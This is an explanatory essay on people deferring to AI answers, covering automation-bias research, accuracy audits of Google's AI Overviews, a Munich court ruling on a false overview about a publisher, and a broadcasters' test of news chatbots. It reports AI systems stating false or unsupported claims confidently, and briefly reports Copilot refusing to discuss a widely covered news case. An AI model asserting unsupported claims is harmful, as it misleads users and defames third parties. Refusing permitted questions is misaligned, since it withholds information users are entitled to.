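# Deferring to AI systems as default sources of answers: trust, hallucination and the crowding out of dissent

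## What deferring to an AI answer means, and three claims to test

Deferring to an AI answer means accepting a claim because it came from a chatbot or an AI-written search summary, without judging the claim itself. People have long deferred to doctors and encyclopedias in the same way. Now a single kind of source answers questions on almost every subject, and its answers often appear where a list of web pages used to be.

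These answers come from large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some people choose to consult them through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but others see their answers without choosing to, because Google by default places an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model, above the ordinary search results. In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 5,000 queries from real users for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), and an overview appeared for 51.5 per cent of them. A person's default source of answers is the one they consult first, usually without comparing it with others.

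### From a list of pages to one answer

A conventional search engine matches a query against an index and returns a ranked list of pages. The reader guesses from titles and addresses which pages are reliable, opens a few, and notices where they disagree. In generative search, the system retrieves pages and a model writes one continuous response from them, with links attached. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) compares this to a librarian who summarises the books at the desk instead of pointing visitors to them.

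Google's overview shows three sources and lists the others after a click, but most are not pages the reader would have seen in the ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18 per cent of the pages returned for a query by either the overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. The overviews' sources also varied more between runs of the same query. On a scale where 1 means identical, the source lists from two runs scored 0.66 for overviews and 0.78 for ordinary search. Trivial rewordings, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed the overviews more. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, likewise found that answers vary over time and between runs. Two people who ask the same question may therefore read different answers without any sign that they differ.

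In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) described other losses before ChatGPT's release. They imagined an American looking for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that each such line serves only the patients of a particular hospital or insurer. A list of results shows the organisations' names, so the user might notice this, but a single answer may give only a number. Similarly, a tenant facing eviction who sees pages from local governments, charities and predatory firms side by side learns that all of these exist. The concern that a single answer can hide this range of sources still holds. Shah and Bender also objected that generated text was not reliably tied to a source. Retrieval has since weakened that objection, though a linked source may still not support the text.

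In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in answers to 11,000 queries. An OpenAI model used 40 per cent fewer of them with web search than without it, and AI Overviews used 60 per cent fewer than the model without search. Words expressing certainty also fell, but by less. The study compared the systems with each other, not with the pages they cited, so it does not establish that the summaries removed doubts expressed in the sources.

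Even before AI answers, many people never compared results. More than 97 per cent of clicks in ordinary search stay on the first page, according to earlier research that Grossman and colleagues cite. Still, going through links seems to deepen learning. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) found support for the idea that people learn a topic more shallowly from an AI synthesis than from links, even when the core facts are the same.

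### Trust, reliance and hallucination

Trust and reliance are different, and it is a mistake to measure one and report the other. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour. Someone may trust a system but not use it because starting it takes too long, or use it without much trust because the deadline is in ten minutes.

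Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the system is right on the kind of question asked. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with a system's capability; when resolution is poor, a person trusts a mediocre system nearly as much as an excellent one. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. For example, a person might rely on a chatbot to reword a letter but not to work out a drug dose.

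Overreliance is following a system's wrong advice when one's own judgment or a quick check would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that also includes handing over decisions a person should have kept. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it err. Deference is not an error in itself, since a person who accepts a correct answer because the system gave it has not overrelied.

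A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that hallucinations are worded as confidently as true statements, so readers can't tell them apart by style. Sometimes the falsehood comes from a source. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before the match took place. The overview cited several pages, but the only one that supported the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

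### Automation bias and the 1999 experiment

Automation bias, a term from research on cockpits, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem that the system did not flag. A pilot makes an error of omission by failing to notice that the aircraft is drifting from its planned altitude because no alarm sounded, although the altimeter shows the drift. Following the system's wrong advice is an error of commission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75 per cent complied, while 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

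Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish users who never look at the contrary evidence from users who see it and follow the system anyway. They use "deference" only for the second group, though the word ordinarily also covers someone who accepts an answer on authority without looking further. Either behavior counts as bias only if contrary evidence was available; otherwise, a user who follows the system into an error has just been unlucky.

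The classic measurement comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, there were 100 events over eight flights, and the aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six. The experimenters told the aided students beforehand that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate.

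Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a false prompt that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Only one student resisted all six false prompts, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

Over all 100 events, Skitka reported, the aided students did better than the unaided ones, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The published abstract leads with the finding that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. By a rough calculation from her averages, the aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, an aid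 that failed on one event in five would have brought roughly no net benefit.

The students did not think especially well of the aid either. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they thought and what they did in another simulation, reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

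Skitka tested some remedies on another 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each prompt reduced errors of either kind. Teaching students about the two errors reduced the number of false prompts they followed from 3.84 out of six under normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events. All these experiments involved students watching gauges in the 1990s, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to chatbots, which researchers have since studied in separate experiments.

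### Why deferring can be rational

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) begins with the fact that everyone relies on doctors, lawyers and auditors, usually without following their reasons. Philosophers have a more formal version, the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms a person, that person will be right most often by adopting its answers outright rather than mixing in their own opinion. Suppose the source is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the person is right on 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the source is right about four times in five, so a person who overrides it on instinct will usually be wrong.

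Lange does not accept the argument in full. A source that is right more often in general may still lack something the user knows, such as a symptom the patient never typed in. An opaque system also gives users no reasons to replace their own, and it shows none of the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's doubt. Lange would therefore have people defer strongly to a proven system except when the question falls outside its proven domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

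The claim depends heavily on what "proven" means. Lange's examples include systems that read medical images, a defined task on which researchers can count errors. A chatbot takes questions on subjects as different as X-rays, tenancy law and boxing, so its reliability is harder to establish.

Patients and clients can mostly rely on human experts without checking their reasoning, because other people and institutions do some of the checking. Experts have track records, and rivals who are glad to point out their mistakes. They also face liability, so a negligent auditor may lose a lawsuit and a licence. How many of these checks apply to an AI answer?

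AI systems have track records, but these are mostly averages over test questions, and a person asking about one medicine cannot easily work out from an average how likely the answer is to be right. Answers also vary between runs, which makes last week's good answer a weaker guide to today's. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast AI systems with calculators, where losing speed at mental arithmetic is less of a worry because the tool is highly reliable and the skill is narrow.

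Competing AI systems are easy to find, and they do not all cite the same sources. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 websites cited most often by OpenAI's model with web search and the 100 cited most often by AI Overviews, and found an overlap of only 24 per cent. Asking a second system may therefore be of some use, though different sources do not guarantee independent errors. But the user has to choose to do this, whereas a rival newspaper will report a competitor's mistake without being asked.

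Liability is the least settled of these protections. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and courts have only begun to decide how far its maker is liable for its false statements. If the harm from an error falls on the user, the company may have less reason to build a system that declines to answer when it does not know enough.

### The three claims

The worry about AI answers breaks down into three claims, any of which could hold without the others.

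*People come to trust a system, and rely on it by habit, before they know how often it errs on their kind of question.* Heavy use by people who have seldom checked the answers would support this claim, as would trust that stays level across subjects in which accuracy differs. It would count against the claim if users check a great deal at first and relax only as the answers hold up, or if they trust a chatbot on recipes but not on medicine, because they would then be adjusting their trust to its accuracy. Popularity alone is weak evidence, since people use quick tools they half distrust. Questionnaires also need care, because what the pilots wrote about engine fires didn't match what they did.

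*People follow wrong answers they could have caught.* An experiment has to show that people could have caught the errors, either because similar people do better alone or because a check was within easy reach. Skitka's 1999 experiment provided the first kind of evidence, since the unaided students missed 3 per cent of events. The claim fails if users spot most of the errors, or if they would have made the same errors anyway. Widespread algorithm aversion would also count against it. Better overall results with AI than without it would not refute the claim, but they would change the remedy, because taking the aid away from Skitka's students would have reduced their correct responses by about five in a hundred.

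*Minority views and warnings of failure lose out.* This claim combines two processes. Views may drop out of the answers themselves, which reduces epistemic diversity, the range of distinct claims or viewpoints in a body of answers on one topic. Warnings may fail inside an organisation, when someone reports that a system has gone wrong and others presume it is right. Evidence for the loss of views would be positions that have solid support in the sources but seldom appear in the answers. Evidence for the failure of warnings would be documented cases of people who raised an alarm, were correct, and were overruled because of the system's reputation or popularity. Prompt corrections after such alarms would count against the claim, as would answers at least as varied as the first page of ordinary search results, which is a fairer baseline than an ideal library. Some existing evidence does point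 against the claim. Grossman and colleagues found that generative search cites the most popular websites less often than ordinary search does, although it also cites government and educational institutions less. Leaving a view out is also not always a loss. Shah and Bender, who are critics of AI answers, warn against placing fringe positions beside well-supported ones just because the two disagree.

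## Google's AI Overviews: accuracy, clicks and a court ruling

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) traces their spread from seven countries that year to 229 in 2025, and Google said in July 2025 that they had more than two billion users. The first widely reported test of how often the answers were right came in April 2026. People had therefore read these summaries for almost two years with no general error rate to go by, which makes overviews a good case for testing whether people trust AI answers before they know how often those answers are wrong.

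### What users could know before April 2026

Google's own statements about accuracy were vague. The company has long warned that AI responses can contain mistakes, and the warning now appears as a line of small grey type at the end of the overview, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Google also said that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model writes from pages that the search engine has retrieved. Readers could tell that Google thought errors were uncommon, but not whether one answer in ten was wrong or one in a thousand.

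Researchers had studied overviews on single subjects. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of overviews on baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority lacked basic medical safeguards. The audit did not measure how often overviews on other subjects were flawed.

Personal experience is a poor substitute for a test of accuracy. If 15 per cent of answers were wrong, the rate later measured for October 2025, about one in five users who carefully checked ten answers would have found no mistakes. Among those who checked only three, about three in five would have found none.

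*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the survey, 77 per cent of adults said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59 per cent said they did so often or extremely often, up from 45 per cent in 2025. The questions covered all search engines, not only Google. The rise could mean that summaries became more common or that people noticed them more.

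Trust in the summaries changed less. Inland News Today's *Americans increasingly say they see AI summaries in search results* (2026) gives Pew figures showing that 58 per cent of people who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, up from 53 per cent in August 2025. Only 7 per cent trusted them a lot, and 41 per cent had little or no trust in them. A quarter found them extremely or very useful.

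More than half of these people had some trust in the summaries in August 2025, before anyone had published a general error rate. This fits only a mild form of the first claim. "Some" trust in a source that is usually right is not obviously too much, and people who had stopped checking would probably be in the small group with a lot of trust. The survey asked about summaries in general, so it can't show whether people trust them less on medicine than on film trivia.

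### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to measure the overviews' accuracy. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI, each with one agreed answer. It ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85 to 91 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

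Oumi automated most of the study. A program ran each search, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages that its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the agreed answer. Oumi's own checking model, HallOumi++, then checked whether the linked passages supported each statement in the overview. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Oumi analysed only overviews whose linked passages it could locate. Oumi's detailed February results cover 1,609 of these overviews, so the 91 per cent figure applies to those and not to all 4,326 searches.

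Some of the errors came from poor sources. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 and linked to a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. In other cases, Google had found a good page but Gemini misread it. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. A reader could have caught that mistake in seconds by clicking the link.

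Oumi also tested grounding, meaning whether the linked sources support what the overview states. Of the 1,609 overviews, 39 per cent were correct and fully supported. Another 52 per cent were correct but contained at least one statement that the linked passages did not support. This standard is strict, because one unsupported detail fails an overview even if its main answer is correct. Of the 4,876 individual statements, 67 per cent were supported. Webb calls the rest hallucinated, meaning that they had no basis in the linked text, but many of them may be true.

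Both The Decoder and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reported that the ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37 to 56 per cent between the two rounds. In Webb's breakdown, however, those percentages cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds, and they are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they come to about 42 and 60 per cent. Grounding probably did get worse, but with so few questions, chance could move the difference by roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

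On the same 158 questions, correct answers rose from 89 to 94 per cent. The overviews became more accurate, but their links became less likely to confirm everything they said. One possible reason is that Gemini draws on text that Google does not show. Oumi could not see what Google gave the model, and assumed that it was the linked passages with their page titles and addresses. If Gemini used other parts of the same pages, some "unsupported" statements had a source that Oumi never examined.

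People reviewed the automated checks only on a small scale. On 25 accurate overviews, Oumi's staff found no false alarms from HallOumi and a miss rate of about 3 per cent. Oumi sells this kind of checking and Webb's article advertises it, which is a reason to want a second audit but not to dismiss the results.

### Google's objections and the choice of questions

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that its questions are not what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This is a fair reply to the complaint about wrong answers, but not to the one about what people search for, since Google's version consists of the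 same kind of question.

SimpleQA is harder than ordinary search in one respect, because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary round. Error rates on it will therefore tend to be higher than on questions not selected for difficulty. OpenAI also designed the set for models without internet access.

In other respects the test may be easier than everyday searches. Every question has a short, settled answer, and with web access the task is mainly to find it. Many people ask questions that a single name or date can't answer, such as whether a rash needs a doctor or whether a company is honest. Oumi's accuracy figure also ignores mistakes outside the answer itself. One overview gave the right age at which the baseball pitcher Dick Drago died, but the wrong date of death. The 9 per cent error rate could therefore be too high or too low for everyday use.

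The Decoder also points out that nobody graded the ordinary search results for the same questions. Websites contain errors too, and a person who skips the overview may land on the same Facebook post about the museum. The test therefore measures how often overviews are wrong, but not how many more errors people see because of them.

### How many errors an hour?

Search Engine Land estimated from the test's 9 per cent error rate that tens of millions of answers may be wrong every hour, since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 per cent of that is 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview, and many don't.

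Estimates of how often Google searches produce AI Overviews vary widely. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7 per cent of trending queries. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded them on about 42 per cent of searches by American volunteers. Grossman and colleagues ran a sample of real queries in December 2025 and found them on about half.

| Share of searches with an overview | Basis | Overviews an hour | Wrong at a 9 per cent error rate |
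|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7 per cent | Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 78 million | 7 million |
| 42 per cent | Agarwal and Sen, volunteers' own searches | 240 million | 22 million |
| 50 per cent | Grossman and colleagues, rounded | 285 million | 26 million |

The figure of "tens of millions" holds in the lower two rows but not in the first. The 42 per cent is probably the best guide to everyday use, because it comes from what people typed at home over two weeks. Trending queries contain few questions, and Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7 per cent of queries phrased as questions, compared with 9.5 per cent of the others.

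The error rate is the less reliable input to this calculation. If everyday searches produced errors at half the SimpleQA rate, the middle row would fall to about 11 million. The total is also a poor guide to the risk on any particular kind of question.

### Do the cited pages support the summaries?

Two larger audits are relevant here, and neither used SimpleQA. Xu and colleagues collected 55,393 trending queries in 19 subject categories from Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They ran each query in a fresh browser so past searches could not affect the results, and saved the overview and the full text of the pages it cited. They split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each claim with those pages.

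The cited pages supported 89 per cent of the claims. Another 7.0 per cent did not appear in the page text that the program could retrieve, and 4.1 per cent conflicted with the cited pages. The conflicts are firmer evidence of misreporting, because a program that reads a page incompletely will count some supported claims as missing. A supported claim can also be false, as in the overview about Jake Paul's victory, which matched its satirical source.

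Oumi found no support for a third of statements, while Xu and colleagues found none for only a ninth, partly because Oumi looked only at the passages behind the links and Xu and colleagues searched whole pages. The two studies also used different questions and checking models. Oumi's figure may be closer to the experience of a reader who clicks through and reads only the highlighted passage.

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable result on sources. The websites that overviews cited scored higher on a numerical credibility scale than the others on the first page of results. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted websites into broad categories, had found the opposite. Nearly 30 per cent of the cited websites did not appear on the first page, which seems inconsistent with Google's description of overviews as backed by "top web results".

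However, how accurately an overview reported a source had little to do with the source's credibility. Citing better websites would therefore do little to reduce the claims that Gemini adds or distorts.

Google says it shows overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality, and that it withholds them on sensitive or dangerous topics. Xu and colleagues did find fewer overviews on politically sensitive subjects. But Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, some of them about possible emergencies, and received an overview for 96.4 per cent.

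The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer should contain and deductions for misleading advice. The overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points. They scored 54.2 per cent on accuracy but 21.6 per cent on completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs a patient should hear about. On questions where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statement to avoid, 22.2 per cent of the overviews contained such a statement.

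These scores are not comparable with Oumi's 91 per cent, because an overview can lose most of its points for what it leaves out even if everything it states is correct. The questions were also unlike most searches, as half had more than 31 words and some were whole conversations. An AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the overviews, although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues did not mark the ordinary search results against the schemes, so the links below an overview may have done no better.

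Even so, if people see overviews answer nine in ten trivia questions correctly and then trust them as much about chest pain, their trust goes beyond what the medical evidence supports.

Overviews were also more likely to cite no source on high-risk questions (17.6 per cent) than on low-risk ones (6.4 per cent). When overviews did cite pages, those pages supported an estimated 56.7 per cent of the cited statements. The estimate corrects for the checking model, which tended to be too strict, as people found when they rechecked 100 of its verdicts. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

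The pages cited in health overviews scored lower than Google's top five search results on four of six standard criteria for health websites. The overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often than ordinary search did, and hospitals and government bodies less often. This conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found across all subjects, though the two audits measured quality differently. Google's ordinary results may also be better for health than for other subjects, because it has long had strict ranking rules that favour hospitals and government bodies.

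Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it. A reader who follows a link and finds that the page confirms the overview therefore learns only that Gemini summarized the page faithfully. The advice may still be bad or incomplete.

### What people do when an overview appears

Before April 2026, opening the links was the main way for a user to catch an error. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025), a Pew analysis of browsing from March 2025, found fewer clicks on links when a summary appeared. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows overviews on particular kinds of query, and people might click less on those anyway.

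Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser. Participants installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026, and were randomly assigned to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched. More than 95 per cent of the people in the first two groups either noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

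People made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites when Google showed an overview, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38 per cent. They also raised the share of searches that ended with no such click from 54 to 72 per cent. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

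The data can also be used to test whether differences between queries distort observational studies. In the group that used Google as usual, people made 0.63 clicks per search without an overview, 0.25 more than per search with one. The experiment estimated that the overview itself reduced clicks by 0.24 per search. For these users, at least, the kind of query explained very little of the difference, and a simple comparison like Pew's would have come close to the right answer.

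Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80 per cent of them. When an overview appeared there, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews further down made no difference. Google does not choose positions at random, so the queries may also differ, but we would expect this pattern if people take the first thing that seems to answer their question.

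The lost clicks do not by themselves show overreliance. More than half of these searches ended without a click even when there was no overview, since people can often find what they need in the previews under the links. An overview that gives the right opening hours saves the reader an unnecessary click. The experiment did not record whether people ended up with correct answers, so it cannot show that they followed wrong ones, but it found that overviews reduce clicks, which leaves readers fewer chances to notice an error.

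Clicks can fall even when trust in AI is not high. Before the experiment, which predated Oumi's results, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some evidence suggests that the effect was stronger among older users and people more comfortable with AI tools, but clicks fell across the sample, including among people with little enthusiasm for AI. These results fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance well, since people with lukewarm opinions of a tool still relied on it instead of searching further.

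People whose overviews were removed made about as many searches as people who kept them, and both groups later gave similar ratings for how easily they had found information and how good the results were. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. That is a reasonable reading of the survey, but people judge convenience better than accuracy, so they might not have known if overviews had given them more wrong answers, or more right ones.

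The third group is harder to interpret, because many people left it. Some removed the extension, and others installed a second one to get around AI Mode. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer links than people with ordinary Google, but they were probably the ones who liked the chatbot best, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what would happen if Google made AI Mode the default. The departures are also evidence against the idea that people will accept whatever AI answer a search engine gives them.

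The missing visits also affect the websites that overviews draw on. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the cited pages, so each lost visit can cost a publisher money. Clicks on Google's own paid links did not detectably fall in the experiment.

### The Munich ruling

Google has defended its overviews partly by saying that people can check them. Munich Regional Court I (2026) examined that argument in case 26 O 869/26 and, on 28 May, ordered Google to stop spreading a series of false claims about a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary.

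In January 2026, people who searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested, saw an overview that began with "Yes". According to the overviews, the company lured customers into subscription traps, charged for services after phone calls that never happened, and kept changing its name to avoid detection. The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the overviews, one of which ended with a warning to be extremely careful. TCI Law explains that Gemini had mixed in information about companies unconnected to the publisher. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

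The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview changed at some point before the judgment, and a later version included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. Although the complaint came from a business with lawyers and concerned a statement that anyone could compare with its sources, it had no visible effect for more than a week.

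Google argued that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. It also pointed to negative reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The legal question was whether the overview was Google's own statement. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to the harm, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. A company is directly liable for its own statements.

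The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, for two main reasons. Gemini had generated a newly worded answer, with its own headings and advice on what to do, instead of a list of results. More importantly, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the output because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

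Earlier rulings had protected search engines because no operator can check the whole web, and because the internet would be unusable without search. The court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, since Google can compare an overview with the few pages behind it, and people can still navigate the web through links without one. The judges also saw that the law would have a gap if Google were not directly liable, because the publisher could not have sued the linked websites over the invented connection, which none of them had asserted.

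At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust information from AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that users' being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose front pages must be accurate for people who read only the headline. The court reasoned that an overview is complete in itself and gives no hint of being unreliable, so users generally have no reason to check it. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to treat them as unreliable and open every link.

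An overview saves time only to the extent that people do not check it, so Google cannot easily promote the time saved while relying on users to check. The court's view of how users behave was a legal judgment about a reasonable reader, not a measurement, but Agarwal and Sen's results fit it. TCI Law suggests a prominent warning at the start of each overview. It doubts that the current small notice at the end would be enough, and notes that the judgment leaves open whether that notice was there in January.

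After the ruling, Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). It also announced an appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports the company's statement that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way overviews work in general. The decision is a preliminary injunction, which Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court. No ruling on the appeal is known. A related judgment from Hamm, based on competition law, may reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice first.

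If the ruling stands, Google will have a stronger reason to prevent false statements about companies, because it could be fined up to 250,000 euros each time it breaches the order. The ruling would protect those whom an overview describes, but it would not directly help a parent who follows an overview's bad advice about a child's head injury.

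## News questions put to AI assistants

Google often shows no AI Overview for breaking news, so people who want an AI answer about current events usually have to ask a chatbot. Asking one is a deliberate choice, and surveys can measure how many people make it and how much they trust the answers. Researchers have also tested the answers, but the best-known results come from models that the companies have since replaced.

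### The broadcasters' study

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer news questions. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search service. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not select them for difficulty.

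The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers. The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing and context, whether each answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a point of view that was not in the cited source. An accuracy fault counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked every significant fault the journalists recorded.

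The journalists found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. More than half of the answers with a significant fault had no significant inaccuracy, so the 45 per cent is not the share of answers that were false. An entirely correct answer could count as faulty because it had no usable link.

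| Assistant | Any significant fault | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

The accuracy column leaves out misquotation, which the journalists graded separately. Gemini had the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. However, it misquoted people more often, and when quotations are included, all four assistants had significant accuracy faults in 18 to 22 per cent of answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45 to about 34 per cent.

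Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. It often named a broadcaster as its source but gave no link, or linked to another organisation. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini met the request by naming the broadcaster. Most people probably don't phrase questions this way, so Gemini's sourcing may be better in everyday use. But many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites and lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had access to more material than usual.

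The graders knew the subject well, but they also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, which gave them some reason to be strict.

Results varied widely by question. Excluding problems with sourcing, journalists found significant faults in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Someone whose trust matched the chatbots' reliability would rely on them for the first kind of question and look elsewhere for the other two.

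Some errors were easy to catch. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Others were much harder to find, and journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Few readers could be expected to do that much work, which complicates the claim that people follow wrong answers they could have caught.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, and not always because they lacked information. Copilot, for example, refused to discuss a Norwegian abuse case that the national broadcaster had covered at length, probably because the subject triggered a safety filter.

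### Old error rates

In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51 per cent in an earlier study in December 2024 to 37 per cent in mid-2025. The share with accuracy faults fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but that could be chance, since the first round had 362 answers and the second 237. The comparison is also uneven because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which may hide some improvement. The second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which may exaggerate the improvement.

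There is no known 2026 repeat of the study. When the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

In a newer test, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results on 22 questions as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. However, they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) likewise reports that chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and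 judgement.

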